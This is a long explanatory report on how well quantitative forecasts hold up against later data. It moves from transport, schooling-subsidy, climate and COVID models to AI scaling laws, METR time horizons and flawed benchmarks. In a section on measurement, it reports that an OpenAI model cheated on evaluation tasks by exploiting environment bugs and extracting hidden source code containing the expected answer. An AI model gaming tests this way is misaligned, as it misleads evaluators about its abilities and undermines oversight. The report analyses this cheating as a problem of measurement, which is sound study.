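Railway forecasts did not become generally accurate after BART. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then operating in the United States, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. ACCESS Magazine (2016) notes that McFadden's methods were available in the literature by then, and questions both the motives and the methods behind such optimistic projections. We can learn little from one successful test of a method about forecasts made by people who don't use it or who want the railway built.

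### A subsidy that the model had never seen

A cleaner test came in 1997, when Mexico's government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. It ran part of the programme as an experiment in 506 villages, randomly assigning 320 to receive the payments and leaving 186 as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of family decisions to data from the control families and pre-payment data from the others, then used it to predict what the subsidised families would do.

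School was free, so the data contained no variation in its price from which to estimate the effect of a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. In the simplest version of their model, a family sends a child to school if the value it places on schooling is at least w, the wage the child would otherwise earn. With a subsidy of b, the family gives up only w − b, so the condition becomes

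value of schooling ≥ w − b.

If families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages, a child who could earn 6,000 pesos a year and is offered 1,000 to attend school should behave like one who could earn 5,000 and is offered nothing. Because wages differ between children, researchers can then use the model to estimate the effect of a subsidy from families who never received one. Todd and Wolpin mention a rival model by other economists that allows subsidies and wages to have different effects, but it needs data from after the programme began.

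Among children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys would attend school under the subsidy, and 74.4% and 76.3% did. These predictions were close, but most of the children would have gone to school anyway, so the better test is whether the model predicted the change in attendance.

The model predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance among girls in the subsidised villages by 10.1 percentage points, which was within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the method of comparison. It predicted a similar effect for boys, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero. The predicted attendance rate for boys was still accurate because the model also tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy, and the two errors offset each other, as with BART. The model did worst on children who had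 fallen behind but had finished sixth grade, overestimating attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though the experiment measured the effects in these small groups imprecisely.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of programmes that nobody had run. One was a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade, which in the model cost about 50% more than the actual programme and raised average schooling by less. The experiment gives this prediction only some indirect support, because predicting the effect of a large payment years away depends more on the model's assumptions about foresight than predicting the effect of regular payments does.

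### Choosing what to leave out

Experiments like Mexico's are rare. Keane and Wolpin argue that researchers needn't wait for them, because existing data often contain several regimes, and a researcher can hold one out for testing. They studied young women's decisions about welfare, work, schooling and children in the United States, where benefits differed greatly between states. They fitted five models to data from California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and tested them on Texas, where benefits were much lower.

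One of the five was a detailed model of women who plan ahead. The others were versions of McFadden's formula, used as flexible curves linking a woman's circumstances to her choices. All five fitted the original states about equally well. Texas had the least generous benefits, but one of the flexible models predicted very high take-up there and missed the share of white women on welfare by about 81 percentage points. This was probably because it described each state's welfare rules with five averages, which are enough to match any pattern of differences between the five states in the data. A random holdout from the same five states would probably not have revealed the fault.

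The model with the best overall score in Texas was a flexible one that included a separate adjustment for each state. Keane and Wolpin had to estimate the Texas adjustment from Texas data, so the model was partly fitted to data from the state it was tested on. They then asked what would happen if the other five states adopted Texas's lower benefits. The same model predicted that many more women would go on welfare and far fewer would work.

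Keane and Wolpin concluded that the planning model was the most trustworthy, although it had scored slightly worse in Texas. They considered its predictions reasonable: welfare use would fall, employment would rise by less than welfare use fell, and schooling would increase slightly. But they also explained that the model's economic assumptions guarantee such results, so its agreement with their expectations was weak evidence that it was right. The flexible models' failure is more informative, because nothing guaranteed it and a good score in Texas had given no sign of it.

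Estimating a model on only part of the data makes it less precise. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, point out that holding data out is wasteful from a Bayesian perspective. The probability a model assigns to all the data is the probability it assigns to the first part multiplied by the probability it assigns to the second part given the first. Comparing models on the second part alone discards the first factor, which is also evidence about which model is better. This supports Diebold's case for full-sample comparisons.

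Their reason for holding data out anyway is that researchers revise their models after looking at the data. Todd and Wolpin, for example, chose the exact form of their families' preferences partly by how well it fitted. Such revisions inflate the first factor and can make a model look better than it is. A modeller who knows that the model will be tested on unseen data has less reason to tailor it. A holdout is therefore worthwhile when the modeller has had room to adjust the model and has not seen the held-out data. If modellers test on Texas, revise the model and test on Texas again, they lose most of the benefit and still have less data for estimation.

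### Separating a bad model from a bad input

Some models predict what will happen given an input that somebody has to assume. A climate model, for example, projects warming from assumed emissions. Emissions depend on economic growth, technology and policy, which climate scientists don't claim to predict. If the warming turns out lower than projected, the model's physics may have been wrong, or emissions may have been lower than the modellers assumed.

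*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed temperatures. The paper then corrected for each projection's inputs by comparing the ratio of warming to forcing in the projection with the same ratio in the observations. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

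If s is the true warming per unit of forcing and F is the true forcing, and the projection used sₘ and Fₘ, the total error splits into two parts:

sₘFₘ − sF = sₘ(Fₘ − F) + (sₘ − s)F.

A forecast's error can come from its inputs or from its model. James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming by roughly half in its middle scenario. Most of that error came from the inputs, because the scenario assumed higher levels of methane than actually occurred, and of refrigerant gases that an international treaty soon restricted. A government relying on the projection would still have prepared for too much warming, but it would have been wrong to reject the model's physics because of that error.

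The corresponding input for AI is the amount of computing power, or the investment that pays for it. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that a benchmark score will rise from 50 to 66 in two years, because each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 points and compute will grow a hundredfold. Compute actually grows tenfold and the score reaches 60, so the forecast was 6 points too high. Rerunning the model with the actual compute gives 58. Overestimating compute growth therefore made the forecast 8 points too high (the input error), and underestimating the effect of compute made it 2 points too low (the model error). To make this check possible, forecasters have to publish the relationship and the assumed inputs along with the final number.

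Correcting a forecast for actual inputs is less reliable for AI than for the climate. Over a few decades, warming has little effect on how much people emit, so actual emissions are close to an independent input. Investment in AI depends on what AI can do. If systems are less capable than a model predicted, investors spend less, and the correction can then attribute to low investment a shortfall that the model's own error helps to explain. When progress is faster than predicted, investment rises and the same problem occurs in reverse. An analyst can still separate errors about investment from errors about the capability it produces, but the result is a fair test only of the link between compute and capability, not of a forecast that also included investment. Compute is also hard to measure because companies often don't disclose how much they used.

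### Scoring models during a pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a rare case in which many teams forecast an unprecedented event and had their forecasts scored within weeks. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly probability forecasts in a common format. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 27 models in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, using a measure closely related to the CRPS. They compared the models with a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at their latest level, with a range based on past changes.

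About two-thirds of the models beat this baseline. Accuracy fell steadily as the forecasts looked further ahead, and errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as errors at one week. A combined forecast, which for most of the period was the median of the teams' forecasts, was more consistently accurate than any single model.

Combining forecasts from several models cancels some of their errors, but not the errors that all the models share. Modellers have many opportunities to make the same mistake when they forecast an event without precedent. If 27 equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts still has 72% of the typical error of one model.

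Teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths could use case counts as an early signal, because deaths follow cases by several weeks, but teams forecasting cases had no equally good signal. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that most case models beat the baseline overall and that combined forecasts did best. But when cases were growing during the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. An average score over the whole period would have hidden that forecasts were least reliable when conditions were changing fastest, which is when hospitals most needed them.

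The disease models did have a well-understood mechanism, the spread of infection from person to person. But the rate at which people infect each other, the key quantity in that mechanism, changed with new variants and with people's reactions to the outbreak, much as Lucas would have expected. The mechanisms in the other cases were more durable. Commuters weighed time against money the same way before and after BART opened, families gave up wages to send children to school with or without a subsidy, and greenhouse gases trap heat at any level of emissions. The tests in these cases also varied the thing that was going to change, whether that was the choice of transport, the price of schooling or the amount of forcing.

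Researchers could test an economic model of AI in a similar way by fitting it to occupations or countries with little automation, then checking its predictions for those with the most. This would be a harder test than predicting next year's growth, but it still wouldn't test the model on a fully automated economy.

### Can anyone verify such a model?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that no test of this kind can establish that a model is true. Proof is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic, where everything relevant is known, but natural systems are open, so some inputs are always missing or uncertain. Quite different models can also produce the same output, so it is a logical error to infer that a model is true because its prediction came true. They hold that successful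 predictions give a model only partial support, and that models are most useful for guiding further study.

McFadden's forecast of BART ridership was almost exact even though two of the beliefs behind it were wrong, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that a model is true. Keane and Wolpin accept this from the start and call their own model "literally false". They argue that engineers' models are also false, yet still predict how a change in design will affect a machine. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this kind of reply in her work on climate models, arguing that we should test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose.

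On that view, McFadden's model was adequate for predicting how many commuters the trains would carry, but not for planning car parks and connecting buses, because it overestimated how far people would walk. Those two separate judgments are more useful than any single verdict on the model would have been.

The reply works best where someone can test the model on a case close to its purpose. The rail and subsidy forecasts could both be checked against an outcome within a few years. If the purpose is to predict growth once machines can do every task, the nearest available tests are still far from those conditions, so the case for the model's adequacy has to rest largely on reasons to think its mechanism will still hold. Economists who disagree about the mechanism will disagree about the forecast, even if they accept every test result so far.

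## How well do extrapolations of AI capability hold up on later data?

Most numerical forecasts of AI capability extend a curve fitted to past results. Unlike a travel forecast that models how commuters choose between train and car, these curves rarely model what produces the results, so the case for trusting them depends mainly on how well such curves have predicted later data.

Many of these curves are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, especially compute, the number of arithmetic operations. A developer can train small models cheaply, fit a curve to their results and predict how a model trained with a hundred times the compute will perform. To backtest the curve, researchers fit it only to models trained with less compute than an existing model, then measure the error in its prediction of that model's performance.

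### Predicting an expensive model from cheap ones

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran this kind of backtest on Pythia, a family of eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By including copies saved partway through training, they covered about five orders of magnitude of compute, a range of 100,000 to 1. They gave the models maths problems and measured the pass rate, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Their main curve was

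−log (pass rate) = E + A / C^α,

where C is the training compute and E, A and α are estimated from the data. E stands for the failures that no amount of compute would remove.

They fitted the curve to the models below a compute limit, predicted the result for the model that used the most compute, then raised the limit and repeated. On school-level problems with up to 100 attempts, the predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about 1% of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the threshold rose to about 3%. Even the reliable predictions for up to 100 attempts had an error of around 10% in −log(pass rate). If the true pass rate is 10%, that means predicting about 8% or 13%.

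*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 100 covers only about five years of growth. But the Pythia models all share one training recipe and one collection of text, while leading developers keep changing both.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried splitting compute into the number of parameters and the amount of training text. This fitted the existing results more closely but wasn't much better at predicting results for the model trained with the most compute. A third curve used the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. The curve's estimated constants were stable even when the fit included only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were no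 more accurate overall. To use it for a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability.

A model's error in predicting text is easier to extrapolate than its ability to solve problems. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 small models and predicted the text-prediction error of runs outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Their formula was off by 0.50% on average, compared with 2.68% for the widely used Chinchilla formula. Their formula has nine adjustable numbers and Chinchilla's has five, so extra flexibility can improve forecasts when there is enough data to estimate the additional numbers.

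### Later models rather than larger ones

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* whether the link between compute and ability stays the same over time. For each level of compute, they estimated the test score that 98% of models stay at or below. They divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

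On four of six tests, the share of newer models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point error can still mean that twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended, 4% instead of 2%. The curve's average error over all six tests was 2.2 points, somewhat lower than the 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignored compute.

The boundary of attainable scores kept rising on competition maths. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a model with 13 billion parameters could attain rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on a test of broad knowledge. An early curve linking size to mathematical ability would have predicted scores far too low a few years later. When the team evaluated another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, the old boundaries mostly held outside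 maths.

Zhang and colleagues tested predictions about later models, but only at levels of compute found in both the earlier and later periods. Schaeffer and colleagues tested predictions about larger models from the same period. Next year's best model will probably be both later and larger than today's, and neither study tested predictions about that combination.

### Six ways to predict next year's best model

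Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the best models' test scores from either training compute or release date. Some of their methods predicted the scores in one step. Others used a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve to predict the test score from that measure. The measure was either Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, or PC-1, a weighted combination of scores on several tests, with weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

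The team compared the methods in a rolling-origin test on 38 models, divided into four groups by release date. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | One step | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The method using release date and PC-1 did best, but the team used release date and Elo for its forecasts because almost all leading models had Elo ratings. In February 2025 it predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If that was the best public result at the start of January, the forecast was six points too high. The paper gives 62.2% for the best public system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a forecast of no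 change would have been 19 points too low against the same result.

The team also predicted 54% for models in a simple setup with few tools. That forecast needs a separate test because the setup affects scores so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple setup, compared with the 62.2% above. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the team predicted 55% for the simple setup and 66% for the other. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the team expected models to match human experts around December 2026. The 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

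### What the time horizon measures

Scores on a fixed test can't rise above 100%, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that systems can complete. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success for each human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%.

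Suppose a system succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It should succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, where its odds of success are 4 to 1. The system itself may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. It also published three doubling times for the best horizon, based on models since 2019, 2023 and 2024. If D is the doubling time in days, the horizon after one year is

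320 × 2^(365 / D) minutes.

| Models since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The forecasts range from about two and a half working days to more than two working weeks, depending only on where the analyst starts the trend.

Models from 2025 offer a small test of the slow and fast rates. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report in March 2025 estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. The table below starts from the 56-minute time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) on METR's original task set, and uses a doubling time of four months for the fast rate.

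| Model | Seven-month forecast | Four-month forecast | Measured (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 96 min | 143 min | 138 min (68–281) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 137 min | 266 min | 289 min (110–1,268) |

The faster rate gave much closer forecasts both times, but the slower forecasts also lie within the measured ranges. Both comparisons depend on the same tasks and the same starting figure. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 90 minutes, which METR's range allows, the seven-month forecast for Opus 4.5 would be 219 minutes, and the result would look far less decisive.

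Claude Opus 4.6 followed about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from the 320-minute time horizon estimated for Opus 4.5, the slowest rate in METR's January table predicts about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, and the fastest predicts about 9. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current figure as about 12 hours, down from 14.5 before METR corrected a mistake in its method in March. That favours the fast rate, but again only weakly, because predictions from the two rates take about 190 days to differ by a factor of 2.3, the ratio between the top of METR's range for Opus 4.5 and its estimate.

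By then both forecasts are close to or beyond what the tasks can measure. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, so those tasks can't be used to tell which forecast, 19 hours or 93, is more accurate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

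### How much depends on the ruler

An estimated doubling time depends on the tasks used as well as on the AI systems tested. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

The curve used to estimate the time horizon also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and got estimates that scored better on held-out data under proper scoring rules. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising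 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This may explain part of the fast growth since 2024. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose twelvefold in nine months, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over the next nine months it rose about fivefold, to 320 minutes. The measurements are too noisy to establish a slowdown from two intervals, but a trend fitted to data that include the easy stretch could overstate later growth.

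Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged but shifts the date when the trend reaches a given length, by about 107 days at the fastest rate and 236 at the slowest. The author also warns that METR may have used stronger people on harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time and can't be detected from the public data.

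### Curves that agree on the past

So far the competing forecasts have all assumed exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Growth could instead slow towards a ceiling, giving an S-shaped curve, or speed up so that each doubling takes less time than the last. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown. It points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

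The curves in the next table are invented, but each passes through 320 minutes in November 2025. With t in years from that date, they are

Exponential: 320 × 8^t

S-shaped: 9,600 / (1 + 29 × 8^(−t))

Accelerating: 320 × (4 / (4 − t))^10.

| November | Exponential | S-shaped | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.0 min | 5.2 min | 5.5 min |
| 2024 | 40 min | 41 min | 34 min |
| 2025 | 320 min | 320 min | 320 min |
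| 2026 | 43 hours | 35 hours | 95 hours |
| 2027 | 341 hours | 110 hours | 5,461 hours |

The forecasts never differ by more than about 20% up to 2025, but by 2027 the highest is 50 times the lowest. The S-shaped curve levels off at 160 hours, while the accelerating curve becomes infinite in November 2029.

Under the log score, past measurements can do little to separate the curves. If the exponential is correct and each measurement is about as uncertain as METR's figure for Opus 4.5, a measurement of a model from November 2024 would favour the exponential over the accelerating curve by a factor of only 1.09 on average. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 27 such models with independent errors, but only one equally precise measurement in November 2026. The S-shaped curve would remain almost impossible to distinguish from the exponential until 2027.

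A backtest that predicts 2025 from earlier years would therefore give all three curves good scores. It could rule out a curve that bends early, but the three differ in how they bend after the data end. Anyone who prefers one of the three has to give a reason from outside the data, such as a limit on investment or AI systems speeding up their own development.

One argument for acceleration is based on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* notes that this fall has tended to be less steep in newer models. If the steepness keeps shrinking linearly, it will reach zero at a finite date. A system would then succeed equally often on tasks of any length, so one that succeeds on most short tasks would have an infinite horizon. But the contributor calls the trend noisy, says that across companies it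 became statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5, and suspects that extrapolating the horizon itself makes more sense.

### Why a backtest can look better than the forecast

A winning method's backtest score usually overstates its accuracy. If six methods were equally good and their backtest errors differed only by luck, the best would still look about 1.3 standard deviations better than average. Analysts also choose which tests to include, which models count as leading ones and where a trend begins, often after seeing the chart. The best available remedy is to publish dated forecasts that later results could contradict, as Pimpale and colleagues did.

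Extrapolations can also be tested on only a few independent results. METR's January estimates cover 14 models, 11 of which were the best available at their release. Several come from the same companies, and all were tested on the same tasks. Some of Pimpale and colleagues' test periods lasted only two months, and they acknowledge having little evidence about longer forecasts, yet they published predictions for 11 or more months ahead.

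A change in how developers build AI can break the trend. Most of the models in Pimpale and colleagues' data improved through larger training runs. Late in 2024, OpenAI's o1 began a shift to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low. But the high SWE-bench forecast seems to have been slightly too high, so forecasters can have good reason to expect a break and still misjudge the direction of the error.

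*METR Time Horizons* links the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A developer can increase the compute it spends on this fiftyfold without a larger budget, by raising its share of total compute from 1% to 50%, but only once. The article therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

Progress at Anthropic had sped up by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If so, a curve based only on training compute would have predicted too little progress. METR's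 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check this properly.

The conclusion also depends on which models are included. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but that the unreleased ones point to a lasting increase in the rate. If an index that normally gains 15 points a year has just gained 30, a single jump implies a gain of 15 points next year, while a lasting increase in the rate implies 30. Someone with access only to public models would have had much less reason to expect 30.

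A trend may also hold on test tasks without describing ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, AI's success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

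Fitting METR's kind of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the October level is well below the 12 hours that METR gives for a model from February. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam's view that reliable performance is improving much more slowly. These figures are rough because two success rates determine each curve exactly and the 80% points lie far outside the range of the data. On this evidence, a forecaster could be nearly right about how fast the 50% horizon grows and still badly overestimate what the systems can do at work.

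## What if the measure breaks before the forecast can be scored?

Scoring a forecast of AI capability requires a measure, such as a test score or a time horizon. Forecasters choose one that works when they write the question, but by the resolution date it may have reached its limit, changed or disappeared. The result can then depend more on how a judge handles the problem than on what anyone predicted.

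### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly,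 while counting it as success includes solutions the model never found.

The choice can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extrapolating from that with the slowest and fastest of METR's January doubling times gives about 11 and 28 hours for late June 2026.

| Cheating runs count as | Measured horizon | Slow forecast (11 hours) | Fast forecast (28 hours) |
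|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | almost exact | 2.5 times too high |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 6 times too low | 2.5 times too low |
| Successes | over 270 hours | over 23 times too low | over 9 times too low |

The slow forecast wins under METR's usual rule and loses under the other two. Scoring a real contest would also require showing that Sol held the record at the time, because the doubling times describe record-holders.

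Cheating matters this much partly because METR is running out of long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the set has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. A system's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Once a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon is beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is 37 hours if its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, but 83 hours if they fall by only 30%. Both estimates are above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR warns that values are unreliable.

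Nikola, who works at METR, had already polled colleagues in late 2025 about a question on the best horizon at the end of 2026. On average they gave about a 40% chance that it would resolve as ambiguous, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will resolve on an updated task set if it is a clear successor and tasks of the same length are comparably difficult. A judge can check that for two-hour tasks but not for 100-hour tasks, because the old set has none that long to compare.

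### One model, two scores on the same day

A measure can also give the same model different scores depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, the program that connects any company's model to the games and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in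 the Standard harness.

Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. A customer who will use the model with its developer's own features may care more about the other score. But suppose someone had forecast an 80% chance of a score above 90% by the end of September. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the adapter counts and 0.64 if it doesn't.

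Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models are scored on that harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations made a large difference to Sol's scores.

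ARC Prize published its two results side by side, but set-ups can also change between one result and the next. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch made a major upgrade to its set-up for that test in February 2026, and that the models it retested then scored significantly higher. Anyone who drew a trend line across that date would mistake the gain from the upgrade for progress in AI.

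### Was 88% too high?

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs, also had faults in the test itself. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the question resolved at 80.9%.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presented an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

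Models passed some of the 82 faulty problems. If they could not have passed any, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, and a forecast of 88% would have been too high however good the models became. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI treats this as a sign that the model had been trained on relevant material. For one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and the model recalled it from a later version of the software.

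Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%. It put the error rate at 5–10% and noted that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The 87% figure is a fair objection to a hard limit of 83.6%, but it is weaker evidence that the problems were sound, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test.

The best model's score of 80.9% means it solved about 404 problems. If it passed all 82 faulty ones, it solved roughly 77% of the remaining 418. If it passed none, it solved roughly 97%. If it passed 31, the figure for GPT-5.2, it solved roughly 89%, close to the forecast of 88%. The median forecast of 94.2% from the ten forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) would be far too high if the result were 77%, but close if it were 97%.

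The 88% forecast was still seven points above the published score. Some respondents had reasoned that the score would climb to a ceiling near 90%, so part of their error was misjudging the test. It is much less clear whether they also misjudged the models, which is mostly what people want to know when they use the score to decide whom to trust about AI.

The automated tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed solutions that had passed and said they would not accept many of them. A score can therefore understate how often models fix the stated bug and overstate how often they produce code a project would use. Nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

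### When organisers replace the test

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. By July 2026 it was auditing that test too, with five engineers reviewing each suspect task, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. Even if a new test is better, switching to it doesn't settle what should happen to forecasts about the old one.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard maths problems. In the June version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, which left 338.

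The same survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But that result came from the old version, which included faulty problems. At the extreme, if a model could never get credit on a faulty problem, 40.7% of the old set would be about 70% of the sound problems, and the forecast would look far too low. The true correction is probably smaller, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

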